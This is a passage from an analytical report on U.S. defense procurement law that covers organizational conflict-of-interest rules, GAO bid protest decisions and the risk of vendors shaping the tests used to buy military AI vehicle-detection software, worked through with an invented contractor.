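Under FAR 9.505-3, the government may not hire a firm to evaluate that firm's own offers or a competitor's "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity". Unlike the rule on work statements, this one lets a firm with a conflict do the work if the contracting officer accepts the safeguards. The rule covers only offers, so if a firm tests a product that the government has already bought, the officer has to rely on the general principle against conflicting roles. The FAR allows this because it tells officers to look for conflicts beyond the four listed situations.

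Under FAR 9.505-4, a contractor that sees other companies' proprietary information while advising the government must sign agreements with the owners to protect it and must not use it for anything else. AI testers may see training data, model settings and detailed lists of failures, all of which would help a competitor. Under the Department of Defense's supplement to the FAR, contracting officers don't have to collect the agreements that cover technical data and software, so the data's owner may need to do its own checking.

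### How much AI work the exceptions let through

FAR 9.505-2 has several exceptions, and a good deal of military AI work fits into them.

| What the company does | May it still sell the product? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends its detector's specifications and test data because the program office asked | Yes | The data concern a product it already provides |
| Refines a draft metric alongside rivals | Yes, if government staff supervise and control the work | The companies act as industry representatives |
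| Builds a prototype detector and writes the specification from it | Yes | It is a development contractor |
| Writes a work statement together with another contractor | Yes | More than one contractor took part |
| Writes the only work statement, but is the sole source of the product | Yes | There is no competition to distort |
| Works alone under contract to write performance criteria for existing products | No | It wrote the specification |
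| Works alone under contract to write a test that goes straight into the work statement | No | Its material led directly to the work statement |

The exception for development contractors is probably the most important for AI. The FAR states that agencies normally pick the firms with the most advanced work, that these firms design around what they already know, and that they can often start production sooner. The government may also have paid for the development. The FAR therefore treats these firms' advantage as unavoidable and not unfair.

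This is a good argument for letting the developer compete, but a weaker one for letting it choose the test. If a radar developer specifies a detection range, a rival can build a different radar and measure its range in the same way. But a developer of software that finds vehicles in video may draw its test video from the same flights as its training video. The test would then measure how closely rivals' training data resembled the developer's. The exception doesn't require the program office to use the developer's test, so the office can let the developer bid and ask someone else to choose the test video.

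The exception for work statements written by more than one contractor relies on companies noticing when another favors itself. This works best when their products have different weaknesses. If every company has trained its system only on daytime video, none has a reason to suggest testing at dusk.

The exception for industry representatives depends on government supervision, but an engineer who has never trained a model can chair the meeting and approve the minutes without realizing that frame-by-frame scoring favors one company's product.

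The conflict rules have a larger gap than their exceptions. The Federal Register definition of biased ground rules covers influence that a firm has through its work on a government contract, but vendors can submit white papers, give demonstrations and comment on drafts without a contract. The rules therefore apply most strongly to a fairly narrow arrangement, in which a single firm writes criteria under contract for a product it did not develop.

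### Avoidance, mitigation and waiver

The contracting officer must look for conflicts as early as possible and avoid, neutralize or mitigate the significant ones before awarding a contract. If a purchase involves a significant potential conflict, the officer sends a written analysis and a plan to the chief of the contracting office before issuing the solicitation. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, officers should also avoid unnecessary delay and paperwork, and they have to formally record their judgment only when there is a substantive issue. An officer who doesn't realize that a benchmark can favor a product might see no issue to record.

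Avoidance means arranging the work so that no conflict arises. Government staff can write the criteria themselves, take advice from several companies, or hire a firm only for tasks that need little judgment, such as labeling video.

Another option is to limit the firm's future contracts. The firm can do the drafting, but it must agree in advance not to supply the product until a fixed date or an identifiable event. The FAR suggests that the restriction on a firm that wrote specifications might end when the agency awards the first production contract. That endpoint suits a truck better than an AI model. If the Air Force uses the same test each year to choose among retrained models, the firm that wrote the test could enter the second competition while its test is still in use. It would make more sense to end the restriction when the Air Force retires the test.

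Mitigation reduces a conflict of interest without removing it. A company might propose an internal firewall, with separate staff, separate files and a ban on discussing the work. An effective firewall can solve the problem of leaked information, because the harm occurs only if people who have seen a rival's data pass it to people preparing a bid.

A firewall that blocks information sharing can't prevent biased ground rules. The engineer who writes the test already knows what the company sells and may share its assumptions about which conditions are normal. The engineer doesn't have to tell the sales team anything, because the favorable criteria end up in a solicitation that everyone can read. An evaluator behind a firewall also still knows which product belongs to the company. The Federal Register proposal warned contracting officers that a firewall against sharing information may not resolve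 a conflict involving an affiliate. However, it allowed stricter barriers between affiliates in narrow industries, where excluding one of them would hurt competition, and left a later contracting officer to decide whether those barriers had been adequate.

Another remedy for unequal access to information is to give the same information to every bidder. This works for a site survey or a technical report. Sharing a held-out test set would be fair to the bidders but would ruin the test, since they could all train on it. The program office would then need new video, and it should budget for that possibility whenever it hires a test writer that also builds models.

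If no other measure resolves the conflict, the agency can waive the rules. The request must be in writing and describe the extent of the conflict, and the approving official must rank at least as high as the head of the contracting activity. The contracting officer then puts the request and the decision in the contract file. A waiver makes the award lawful but doesn't change the test, so any criteria that favored one product still do.

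### Major defense programs

A stricter rule applies to major defense acquisition programs (the department's largest weapon purchases) and to programs likely to become major ones. It comes from a 2009 statute and now appears in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026). The vehicle finder wouldn't qualify on its own, but it might be part of a new drone program that does.

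The rule covers "systems engineering and technical assistance". The definition lists developing test requirements and evaluating test data as an example, alongside deriving requirements, determining specifications and independently verifying a contractor's work. It requires only "a combination" of such activities, not substantially all of them, so a firm that writes tests and evaluates the results is much more likely to fall under this rule than under FAR 9.505-1.

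Any contract for this work must bar the firm and its affiliates from developing or producing a weapon system under the program as a contractor or major subcontractor. The department must also get its systems engineering advice from federally funded research centers or other sources independent of the program's contractor.

Nobody can waive the ban, but the head of the contracting activity may grant an exception after deciding that the department needs the firm's expertise and that an agreed plan will keep its advice objective. That official can't delegate the decision. For purchases above $1 billion, the contracting officer must brief a senior executive before rejecting a bidder's mitigation plan but not before accepting one, which probably makes acceptance a little easier.

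The ban on subcontractors also applies only to "major" subcontracts, which are those that reach $55 million, or that reach both 10 percent of the main contract and a separate dollar threshold for cost data. If a firm writes the tests for a drone and later gets a $20 million subcontract to supply its vehicle-detection model under a $1 billion production contract, the subcontract is worth only 2 percent of the main contract. The ban doesn't apply, even though the drone's usefulness may depend on that model. The contracting officer would have to rely on the general rules in FAR 9.505, which don't set a minimum size.

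The Department of War exempts design and development contractors here too. Its accompanying guidance advises officials to consider putting advisory and design work in separate contracts. That is sensible for AI, because a firm hired to tune a model can easily start proposing how to measure the model's success.

### The law in late 2026

Regulators proposed rewriting these rules in 2011 but withdrew the proposal a decade later. Congress then passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act in December 2022. Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox From Guarding the Henhouse* traces the law to public anger at a consultancy that had advised drug companies and their federal regulator at the same time. The Act required the FAR Council to define the three kinds of conflict, add examples and supply standard clauses. The council missed its 2024 deadline and published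 its proposal in January 2025.

An executive order then directed the council to rewrite the whole FAR, keeping only what statutes require or what is "essential to sound procurement". The council released its new Part 9 on August 15, 2025. Schwabe's *Updates to FAR Contractor Qualifications, Protests, Quality Assurance, and Terminations* describes the changes as focused on word count and plain language. The new part kept subpart 9.5 but left out the January proposal. The omission is odd because a statute, the 2022 Act, requires the new definitions and clauses.

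The overhaul changed little in subpart 9.5. A marked-up comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring shows the same section headings before and after. The rule that mentions test requirements also has the same wording as the older codified version, *9.505-1 Providing systems engineering and technical direction* (2026). In January 2025, the agencies behind the proposal criticized the old text for giving officers few specific procedures and no standard clauses. The overhauled text still has no standard clauses.

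| Matter | Overhauled subpart 9.5 | January 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of conflict | Two principles and four rules | Defines all three kinds |
| Affiliates | The four rules don't mention them | Definitions and examples include them |
| Commercial products | Covered | Exempt, although commercial services are covered |
| Clauses | The officer writes them for each purchase | Standard clauses on disclosure, mitigation and future contracts |
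| Accepting a conflict that remains | Requires a waiver | The officer may accept impaired objectivity, but never an unfair competitive advantage |
| Waivers | Must describe the extent of the conflict | Must also explain why other methods would not work |

The loss of the proposal has mixed effects for AI. The proposal would have required bidders to disclose their conflicts, and one of its examples was a firm that directs a system's engineering while an affiliate tests the system. But its exemption for commercial products might have excluded many AI models from the rules, especially those the government buys as finished software. The current text is vaguer but applies to every kind of purchase.

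Department of Defense contracting officers have used the overhauled FAR Part 9 since February 17, 2026, when the Department of War's class deviation took effect. A class deviation requires officials to follow wording that differs from the codified FAR, so the old version remains codified while contracting officers use the new one.

The council is also turning the overhaul into formal regulations. The January 2025 proposal would have moved organizational conflicts into Part 3, on business ethics. But the council's June 2026 changes to Part 3 were mainly stylistic, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity Specific Process* still describes that part as covering personal conflicts. On September 18 the council proposed a formal version of Part 9, with comments due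 by October 19, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. A final rule could still carry out the 2022 Act, but until one is issued, the deviation governs the department's FAR purchases. Prototype agreements mostly fall outside these rules.

### A worked example

Suppose the Air Force pays an invented company, Tarn Analytics, $2 million for a test suite for AI models that find vehicles in video. Tarn selects the video, defines recall and false alarms, writes the scoring code and recommends a pass mark of 85 percent. Three months later, the program office copies Tarn's metrics and pass mark into the statement of work for a competition to supply the model. Tarn bids. Its sister company, Tarn Range, bids on a separate contract to test every bidder's model before the Air Force picks a winner.

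The contracting officer first considers Tarn's bid for the model. FAR 9.505-1 probably doesn't apply, because Tarn developed test requirements but didn't supervise design, resolve interface problems or direct other contractors. FAR 9.505-2 applies because Tarn's material led directly to the work statement.

The officer then checks the exceptions. Several companies sell vehicle finders, so Tarn isn't the sole source. It also had no part in developing the product. Tarn might argue that more than one contractor prepared the work statement, because it hired another company to label the video. The officer should be skeptical, since a company that labels video has no say in the pass mark.

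Tarn therefore faces exclusion from the first supply contract. Before withholding an award on these grounds, the officer must give Tarn the reasons and a chance to respond. Tarn will probably offer a firewall and evidence that its model team never saw the test video. That would ease the concern that Tarn trained its model on the test video, but the competition would still use the conditions, metrics and pass mark that Tarn chose.

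If the officer thinks Tarn's model may be much better than the others, the Air Force could discard the suite and have government testers write new criteria and collect new video. Tarn could then argue that its work no longer leads to the work statement, though a rival might still challenge the award in a bid protest, where GAO would look for hard facts. The remaining option is a waiver, but even then the Air Force should replace the video, because otherwise it would compare products on a test that one of the bidders wrote.

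If Tarn stays in the competition, the officer should exclude Tarn Range, which would otherwise evaluate the offers of its sister company and that company's rivals. FAR 9.505-3 prohibits this without proper safeguards. The rule mentions a contractor's "own offers" and not an affiliate's, but the officer can also rely on the general principle against conflicting roles. Sending only Tarn's model to an independent laboratory would not be enough, because Tarn Range could help Tarn just as much by scoring the rivals harshly. The laboratory would have to test every model, which would leave Tarn Range with almost nothing to do.

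If Tarn is out of the competition, Tarn Range no longer has a sister company's bid to protect. It may still be reluctant to report faults in the test suite, but the Air Force can manage that risk by sending staff to watch the tests and having another laboratory rescore a sample.

The officer must also check whether Tarn's suite shaped the testing contract, since FAR 9.505-2 covers services as well as products. If the suite runs only on equipment that Tarn Range owns, Tarn has written the ground rules for its sister company's bid, and the officer should exclude Tarn Range or have the suite rewritten so that any qualified laboratory can run it.

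If the vehicle finder were part of a major drone program, Tarn's original contract would normally have barred both Tarn and Tarn Range from developing or producing the drone. Tarn then couldn't bid for the model as a main contractor or major subcontractor. The ban might not stop Tarn Range from running tests, because independent testing is arguably neither development nor production, so the officer would still need to apply FAR 9.505-3.

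These issues would have been easier to settle before Tarn signed the first contract. The Air Force could have included a clause barring Tarn and its affiliates from the supply and testing contracts for as long as the Air Force used the suite. Tarn could then have decided whether $2 million was worth that restriction.

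## Bid protest decisions on requirements shaped by vendors

If the Air Force let Tarn Analytics compete under criteria that Tarn had written, a rival could file a bid protest, a formal challenge to the terms or award of a government contract. GAO decides most of these protests. Its lawyers read the agency's files, occasionally question witnesses, and have 100 days to decide. If they find a serious error, they "sustain" the protest and recommend a remedy.

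GAO's published decisions are probably the best public evidence of how companies influence military requirements, because GAO's lawyers see emails and drafts that outsiders rarely do. The decisions discussed here involve a bomb, a radar jammer, command-and-control software and several kinds of services. None concerns a test for an AI model, so applying them to AI takes some judgment.

### What a protester has to prove

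GAO's *Northrop Grumman Systems Corporation--Mission Systems* (2021) requires a rival protesting a conflict of interest to identify "hard facts" that show an actual or potential conflict. Suspicion or inference is not enough, so the rival can't win just by showing that the requirements suit the winner. For the vehicle finder, a hard fact might be a contract under which the winner wrote the test, or emails in which an Air Force engineer discussed a job with the winner while choosing the metrics. Finding the same 85 percent figure in the winner's brochure and the solicitation would only be grounds for suspicion.

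Once hard facts establish a conflict of interest, GAO presumes that it did harm unless the agency shows that it made no difference. The rival doesn't have to prove that the conflict changed any requirement. GAO presumes harm because this kind of harm is often impossible to demonstrate, since nobody can rerun the drafting with an unbiased engineer and compare the results.

Agencies still have a strong defense if the contracting officer seriously examined the conflict, because GAO then accepts the officer's conclusion unless clear evidence shows it was unreasonable. Many of these disputes are therefore about how well the officer investigated.

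The presumption of harm also limits what the decisions can prove about capture. When GAO sustains a protest over a conflict of interest, it has found that someone was in a position to skew the criteria and that the agency failed to rule this out, but usually not that the criteria were any worse as a result.

### The small diameter bomb

GAO's *Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2005) is about a requirement that the Air Force deleted during a competition and brought back after choosing a winner. In September 2001, the Air Force hired Boeing and Lockheed Martin to develop competing designs for a small bomb that fighters and bombers could carry. It planned one version for fixed targets and a later one for moving targets, and told the companies it would judge them on both versions.

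In January 2002, the program office noted that users saw the moving-target version as the key one and the fixed-target version as a "stepping stone". It listed moving targets as a strength for Lockheed and a weakness for Boeing. That May, the Secretary of the Air Force approved deleting the moving-target requirements. The program then removed them from the evaluation, except for a pass/fail check that each company had some way to add the capability.

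Boeing won in August 2003. That month, the Air Force learned it might have surplus money for moving targets after all, and in November it approved adding them to Boeing's contract without a competition.

In 2000, Darleen Druyun, one of the Air Force's most senior purchasing officials, asked Boeing to hire her daughter and her future son-in-law. Boeing hired both and created a position for the daughter. Druyun joined the company in January 2003. In October 2004, as part of a criminal plea, she admitted that these favors and her own wish to work for Boeing had influenced her decisions on matters affecting the company. Lockheed filed its protest with GAO the next month.

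The Air Force attributed the change to a projected $385 million shortfall in the program, which arose when the Pentagon reordered its priorities after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It also argued that Druyun had played no significant part and that only the command representing the users could set requirements.

GAO concluded from emails and memos written at the time that Druyun had been heavily involved. In February 2002, her supervisor had removed her as the official in charge of choosing the winner. But he and a colleague each thought the other had taken over the role, so Druyun kept doing much of the work. She ordered a plan to speed up the program, commissioned an outside review of Lockheed's technology, and saw the briefing on the proposed changes before her supervisor did.

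Her outside review also led to a new criterion that the bomb land within four meters of its target. The user command was officially in charge of requirements and objected because it wanted to measure "weapons effectiveness" instead, but it lost the argument. A similar choice arises with the vehicle finder, where recall is easy to score but the command cares about whether its analysts find more vehicles.

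GAO sustained the protest because the Air Force hadn't shown that Druyun's bias didn't harm Lockheed. GAO agreed in a footnote that the evidence didn't establish that the requirement would have been kept without her, or that Lockheed would have won if it had been kept.

The remedy was limited, partly because Boeing had already done much of the work on the fixed-target version. GAO expected a competition for the moving-target version and left the Air Force to decide whether other companies could join. It also withheld a recommendation that the Air Force repay Lockheed's bidding costs, because Lockheed had a possible conflict of interest of its own. An Air Force general who had worked on the bomb on behalf of its users went straight to Lockheed after retiring and later helped lead its effort to win the contract. The Air Force eventually held a wider competition, which Raytheon won in 2010 against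 Boeing, by then partnered with Lockheed. The moving-target version, which was "key" to users, was still in development eight years after the Air Force had deleted it.

Druyun committed a crime, so her conduct goes well beyond ordinary capture. But an honest official could have deleted the same requirement for lack of money, and Boeing would have benefited just as much. Deletions are also hard to notice, because nothing in the remaining specification looks odd. If the Air Force dropped forests from the vehicle finder's test to save money, a reviewer could ask which bidder had been doing well in forests. A contract change that restored forests after the Air Force had picked a winner would be another warning sign.

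### The Navy's radar jammer

The engineer in the jammer dispute was much more junior than Druyun, and did a job that someone must do in every AI purchase. In 2018 the Navy paid Northrop Grumman and L3 Technologies, which became part of L3Harris in 2019, to demonstrate technology for an aircraft pod that jams low-band radar. The Navy used what it learned to write specifications for a much larger development contract. The engineer attended both companies' design meetings, reviewed their test plans, and helped write the specifications and evaluation criteria.

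In August 2019 an L3Harris employee contacted the engineer about an old job application. That month, the engineer proposed a rewrite of a draft requirement on jamming performance that was too vague to measure. The rewrite added a table of performance figures based on analysis by the engineer's team. The Navy issued the solicitation on September 9. The engineer applied for a job at L3Harris four days later, had an offer by September 25, and kept contributing to the specifications until leaving the Navy on November 1.

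The Navy chose L3Harris in December 2020 at $544 million, although Northrop had bid $496 million. The Navy had rated Northrop's proposal unacceptable because of a problem under a separate, classified part of the purchase. Northrop protested, the Navy investigated and found no harm, and Northrop protested again.

The Navy pointed out that the engineer couldn't approve anything and that officials at least two levels higher had signed off on every change. GAO was not persuaded, because the Navy hadn't explained how those officials made their decisions or how much they relied on the engineer's expertise. This objection applies at least as strongly to AI, because a senior official can see that "85 percent recall" is measurable but may have no independent view on whether the threshold should be 85 or 92 percent, or on which video to use.

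The Navy's stronger argument was that the evaluators had given L3Harris a significant weakness on the requirement the engineer had rewritten and had found no fault with Northrop on it, which suggested that the rewrite hadn't helped L3Harris. GAO called this reasoning circular and said the Navy should have examined the specifications for bias instead of the scores. Evaluators take a specification as given, so the Navy couldn't tell from their scores whether different numbers in the specification would have served it better.

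The engineer's table may still have been right. The change replaced an unmeasurable requirement with a measurable one, which is usually an improvement, and GAO did not find that the figures favored anyone.

GAO normally recommends excluding a company if the agency can't mitigate the conflict. GAO considered exclusion neither feasible nor desirable here, and it would have left the Navy with one bidder, whose proposal the Navy had already rejected. GAO instead recommended that experts without a conflict review the engineer's contributions and decide whether those contributions matched the Navy's actual requirements. The Navy would then take revised proposals and choose again. In August 2024, three years after the decision, the Navy awarded L3Harris a development contract worth about $587 million.

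Few companies can build some kinds of military AI, so an independent review of the criteria is probably often a more realistic remedy than excluding a vendor. Such a review is possible only if the program office knows who proposed each metric, who supplied the data and when. The Navy could reconstruct the engineer's edits down to the day, but a program office that settles its metrics in video calls with vendors may not be able to do the same.

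### Advice that became a requirement

Agencies can realistically exclude a vendor that shaped the requirements when other companies can do the work. In GAO's *Energy Systems Group* (2010), the Navy was buying energy-saving improvements for its base in Norfolk, Virginia. Energy Systems Group had written a feasibility study for the project. Crowell & Moring's *GAO Ups the Ante on Biased Ground Rules OCIs* (2010) explains that the Navy was at the time considering giving the company the job without a competition. The Navy then decided to hold one and based about 80 percent of its requirements on the study.

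The Navy excluded the company, which protested that nobody was planning a competition when the company wrote the study. The contracting officer agreed that neither side had known how the Navy would use the study, but had concluded that the company still set the ground rules and that releasing the study to the other bidders didn't solve the problem. GAO upheld the exclusion.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose a vendor is paid to study how analysts search drone video and recommends what vehicle-detection software should do, expecting the Air Force to buy its product without a competition. If the Air Force holds a competition instead and copies the recommendations into its requirements, it may have to exclude the vendor. The vendor could try to claim the exception for development contractors if it had been building the product as well as studying the need. Otherwise, it could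 be excluded even if it had acted in good faith.

This strictness might lead a well-advised company to refuse to write a useful study, and it might lead a program office that likes a company's product to avoid competition for fear of losing that product. The office can prevent both problems by deciding, before it commissions the study, whether it intends to hold a competition.

In the Energy Systems case, the company that wrote the study was also the bidder. The link is harder to spot when an adviser changes jobs, as in GAO's *Dell Services Federal Government, Inc.* (2017). The Department of Education bought nearly all its computer services from Dell under one contract. In 2011 it hired another firm, Bowhead, to analyze that contract and gave a Bowhead employee copies of Dell's proposals. Bowhead described four options, one of which was to divide the work among several contracts, and the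 department later planned six.

By 2017 the Bowhead employee was chief technology officer of a company that had teamed with SRA, which was interested in competing for the first of those contracts. In February he sent SRA two of Dell's old proposals. SRA reported this to the department eight days later, but described him as a low-level administrative employee. The contracting officer soon decided the leak would do no harm, mainly because the technology in the proposals was out of date.

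GAO sustained Dell's protest. The department had overlooked that one proposal listed ten years of Dell's labor rates, including rates Dell was still charging. GAO told the department to reconsider the effect of the leak and to investigate the conflicts properly.

GAO did not decide whether the employee's earlier work had also biased the ground rules. The department said it hadn't used Bowhead's analysis to plan the new contracts, while Dell pointed out that the plan resembled one of Bowhead's options. GAO thought the question needed more investigation. A resemblance to one of four options is fairly weak evidence, since dividing up a large contract is a common idea.

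Bowhead's contract barred both the company and its individual employees from follow-on work. If Tarn's contract had the same restriction, somebody would have to enforce it years later, when Tarn's engineers worked elsewhere. The Air Force could ask every bidder whether anyone on its team had worked on the test. It would also be wise to replace the hidden test video from time to time, since an engineer who has left Tarn may remember what was in it.

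### Conflicts that agencies examined well or badly

Most agencies now know that they should investigate a conflict, so protesters often have to argue that the investigation wasn't good enough. GAO's *Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2025) shows how difficult that can be. The Air Force wanted a contractor to build prototypes of a light, mobile command post. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), one of five bidders, was already working under another contract to integrate the command-and-control software that the command post would use. If SAIC won, it would have to advise the Air Force on the risks of combining the software with the command post, and it might be reluctant to criticize its own work.

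After an earlier protest by Lockheed, the contracting officer had investigated all five bidders and recognized at least a perception that SAIC might favor its own product. The Air Force therefore changed the competition so that it would supply the software itself later and would not count it as meeting any requirement used to judge the bids. It also planned six government design reviews and kept the final say over SAIC's recommendations.

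Lockheed argued that the Air Force's final say mattered little if it still relied on SAIC's advice. GAO had accepted a similar argument in an earlier case and repeated the point in the jammer decision. But it denied Lockheed's protest because it found that the Air Force had done more than rely on having the final say.

The change to the scoring seems the most convincing of the Air Force's measures, because it removed an advantage from the competition instead of asking people to ignore it. The vehicle finder's program office could do something similar by discarding the part of a test that one bidder had helped to build. Design reviews are less useful if the government staff who attend can't tell when a contractor's advice is biased. GAO checked that the Air Force had a reasonable plan, but not whether its reviewers had the expertise to carry it out. Government expertise in AI is limited, so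 a plan could satisfy GAO and still fail in practice.

Lockheed originally also claimed that SAIC had biased the ground rules, but it didn't respond to the Air Force's answer, so GAO treated the claim as abandoned. Shortly before the 100-day deadline, the Air Force waived the conflict rules for SAIC. Lockheed challenged the waiver, but GAO dismissed the challenge because it had already found no merit in the conflict claims.

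GAO also rejected Lockheed's objection about inside information. The contracting officer had found that all five bidders had nonpublic information from other Air Force work, and put more of it into a library that all of them could use. Lockheed challenged SAIC's internal firewall but not the library, so GAO saw no harm to Lockheed even if the firewall was weak.

An agency can take sensible precautions and still lose a bid protest if it doesn't write down its reasoning. In GAO's *Castro & Company, LLC* (2025), the Federal Election Commission wanted accounting help worth about $1.8 million over five years. The winning company already supplied the agency with a contract specialist, who worked for the official making the selection. That official noticed the possible conflict, kept the specialist out of the competition, and had the bids sent only to her email account.

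But she had no record of her analysis, and GAO sustained the protest. Her precautions also covered only the competition. After the award, the winner would do accounting work for an office while its own employee helped that office manage contracts, possibly including the winner's. The same gap could appear in an AI purchase if the office kept a test contractor away from the bids but later let it judge updates to a model sold by the contractor's parent company.

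A contracting officer who notices a possible conflict would be wise to write a page about it, even where the overhauled purchasing rules don't require a formal record. The Election Commission's officer apparently did much of the work, but GAO could not check it.

GAO sustained three protests about firms judging their own work within six months, including Castro's, according to Ward & Berry's *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* (2026). Fox Rothschild's *OCIs* (2025) recounts that in another of the three, brought by DirectViz, GAO rejected the agency's analysis of the conflict as insufficient. In the third, brought by Solutions71, GAO found that the agency hadn't meaningfully considered that an affiliate of the winner would review the winner's work. That closely resembles Tarn Range testing Tarn's model, and the lesson should apply to AI with little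 change. But three decisions are too few to establish a trend, and these were about judging work, not drafting the criteria for it.

### How often protests succeed

GAO received 1,688 cases in fiscal 2025, of which 1,617 were protests and the rest were requests for costs or reconsideration (GAO, 2025). It decided 380 cases on the merits and sustained 53.

| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Decisions on the merits | Sustained | Share of merits decisions sustained | Effectiveness rate |
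|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 581 | 85 | 15% | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 59 | 13% | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 188 | 31% | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 61 | 16% | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 53 | 14% | 52% |

The effectiveness rate also counts protests in which the agency offered to fix something before GAO ruled. Agencies often do this, so about half of protesters get some relief even though GAO sustains few protests. The relief may be limited. The Navy ended Northrop's first protest by promising to investigate the jammer engineer, then confirmed its original choice.

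These figures don't measure how often vendors influence requirements. Agencies don't have to report why they took corrective action, and the most common reasons for sustaining protests in 2025 were mistakes in evaluating proposals and prices or in rejecting bids. Companies also file many protests at the Court of Federal Claims, as SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* notes, and GAO's count excludes them.

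Outsiders would struggle to estimate the rate because GAO sees only the conflicts that a rival has discovered. Lockheed learned of Druyun's bias only because prosecutors pursued her over her job talks with Boeing and she changed her account after agreeing to take a lie-detector test. The Air Force did not produce the notes on each company's strengths until nearly two weeks after GAO's hearing ended. GAO held hearings in only three cases in fiscal 2025, so a subtler influence on a metric could easily remain hidden.

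### Who can protest, and when

Only a company with a direct economic interest in the contract can protest, which in practice means an actual or prospective bidder. The soldiers who will use the system can't protest, and neither can testers who think the criteria are poor or members of the public.

AI companies that hope to sell software as part of someone else's system can't bring these protests either. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had hired CACI, a large contractor, for a project that included software for finding objects in imagery. Percipient.ai sold such software but didn't bid because it couldn't supply the whole project. It later sued, arguing that the agency had broken a law that favors commercial products by letting CACI develop new software without properly considering Percipient's. A panel of the Federal Circuit appeals court let the suit proceed in 2024. In *Percipient.ai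 v. United States* (2025), the full court reversed that result and held that Percipient lacked standing because it was neither an actual nor a prospective bidder for the contract.

The ruling could greatly affect a product like the vehicle finder. If the Air Force buys it separately, rival AI companies can protest a biased test. If the Air Force buys a whole drone and lets the main contractor pick the detection software, those companies will usually have no contract to protest. The main contractor could then choose the software using a test that its own subsidiary wrote. Vendors sell a good deal of military AI as part of larger systems, so the restriction probably prevents more of the knowledgeable critics from protesting than it would in truck purchases.

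Small purchases can escape review too. When the Department of Defense places an order under an existing contract with several companies, GAO can generally hear a protest only if the order is worth more than $35 million. The command-post order was well above that limit, but a vehicle finder might cost a tenth as much. GAO also has less authority over prototype agreements.

Protest deadlines are short. A company must normally challenge the wording of a solicitation before bids are due, and Lockheed filed its command-post protest on the day of the deadline. For most other complaints, a company has ten days from when it knew or should have known of the problem. These limits work for a truck specification, because an engineer can check it for odd dimensions in an afternoon. But a flaw in an AI benchmark may appear only after a company has run its model and studied its errors. By then it may be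 too late to protest the benchmark, even if the company could not have found the flaw by reading the solicitation.

The rules allow more time to protest when a conflict comes to light later. GAO accepted Lockheed's protest about the bomb more than two years after the requirement had changed, because Lockheed could not have known about Druyun's admissions earlier. GAO also told the Education Department that Dell didn't have to protest SRA's conflicts until the department indicated that it considered SRA eligible.

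GAO can only recommend a remedy, so a protester that wins may still get very little, though agencies nearly always comply. GAO reported in November 2026 that every agency had fully implemented its recommendations in fiscal 2026. It had reported only one refusal in fiscal 2025, but that refusal came from the Air Force, in a dispute over when a product had to meet a criterion.

### Criteria that are too weak

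Protest law gives companies several ways to challenge criteria that shut them out, even without proof of a conflict of interest. If the vehicle finder's specification required a video format that only one vendor used, a rival could protest that the requirement was unduly restrictive, and the Air Force would have to show that it reasonably needed that format.

Protesters have a much harder time challenging criteria for being too easy. GAO generally declines to hear complaints that a specification should be stricter, because it sees its role in protests as protecting competition, and stricter specifications usually mean fewer competitors. It also leaves agencies to define their own needs. A decision excerpted in Wifcon's *FAR 11*, an online digest of protest rulings, began from the principle that agencies define their needs. The dispute was over a product for killing hospital bacteria. The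 protester argued for a more technical definition of effectiveness, and the buyer replied that a study had found fewer bacteria when people used the winner's product.

This suggests that protests protect vendors from criteria that are too narrow but usually don't protect users from ones that are too weak. The bomb decision is an important exception. The Air Force had made its requirements easier by deleting moving targets, and Lockheed won its protest because the deletion took away Lockheed's advantage and the company had hard facts about a biased official, Druyun. Without her confession, Lockheed would probably have had only a complaint that the Air Force should have asked for more.

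A company can also win a protest if an agency announces a strict criterion and then relaxes it for one bidder. The Air Force's refusal in fiscal 2025 came from such a dispute. It wanted portable satellite terminals that could automatically track satellites and had a particular certification. When a bidder asked, the Air Force said terminals had to be certified at the time of the bid. ATP Gov offered a fully certified terminal for about $300 million. iGov offered one for about $180 million that needed modifying to track satellites and then recertifying. The Air Force chose iGov and let it seek the certification later.

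GAO sustained ATP's protest in December 2024. ATP said it would have offered a more capable terminal if it had known certification could wait. GAO recommended that the Air Force either apply its stated criterion or change the criterion and invite new bids. The Air Force did neither, citing cost, delay and national security. ATP had filed too late to trigger an automatic stop to work during the protest, so iGov had kept working on the contract, which made a change more expensive.

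GAO's recommendation would have let the Air Force drop early certification, as long as every bidder could take advantage of the change. GAO was protecting ATP's right to compete under the published rules, not the users' interest in a terminal that was already certified. A similar dispute could arise if a vendor's current model failed the vehicle finder's test and the Air Force accepted a promise that the next version would pass. A rival could object to the special treatment, but it couldn't insist that the Air Force keep the pass mark.

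Protests can even weaken criteria, since a company whose product can't meet a demanding safety requirement may challenge it as unduly restrictive. GAO gives agencies more discretion when a requirement concerns national defense or human safety, so a program office that wants 95 percent recall and can explain why it needs it has a good chance of keeping the requirement.

Suppose the vehicle finder's draft test contains no video of vehicles under trees. A company whose software works well in forests can ask the program office to add some, but GAO would probably not order the office to do so. The company's protest would have a better chance if the office included trees at first and then ignored them when it scored the winner, or if the engineer who removed them was negotiating a job with a competitor. If every company's software performs badly under trees, all of them benefit from the omission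 and none has a reason to protest, while the unit that has to search a forest isn't allowed to file a protest.

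## Writing the requirement and the specification

Bid protests rarely fix criteria that are too weak, so a unit that has to search a forest depends on the people who write the vehicle finder's requirement and specification. The command and the program office's engineers have to state the mission, list the operating conditions, decide how much each kind of error matters, choose measures and thresholds, and name the evidence they want. It helps to do this in order, because a drafter who has already seen a product find 93 percent of vehicles will struggle to judge with an open mind what the mission needs.

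Vendors can lawfully contribute to every step. The *FAR Overhaul* text on describing agency needs requires officials to use market research, which means finding out what companies sell and how well it works. Where practicable, officials should let potential bidders comment on requirements and suggest alternatives, within conflict-of-interest rules. They may restrict competition only as far as necessary to meet the agency's needs.

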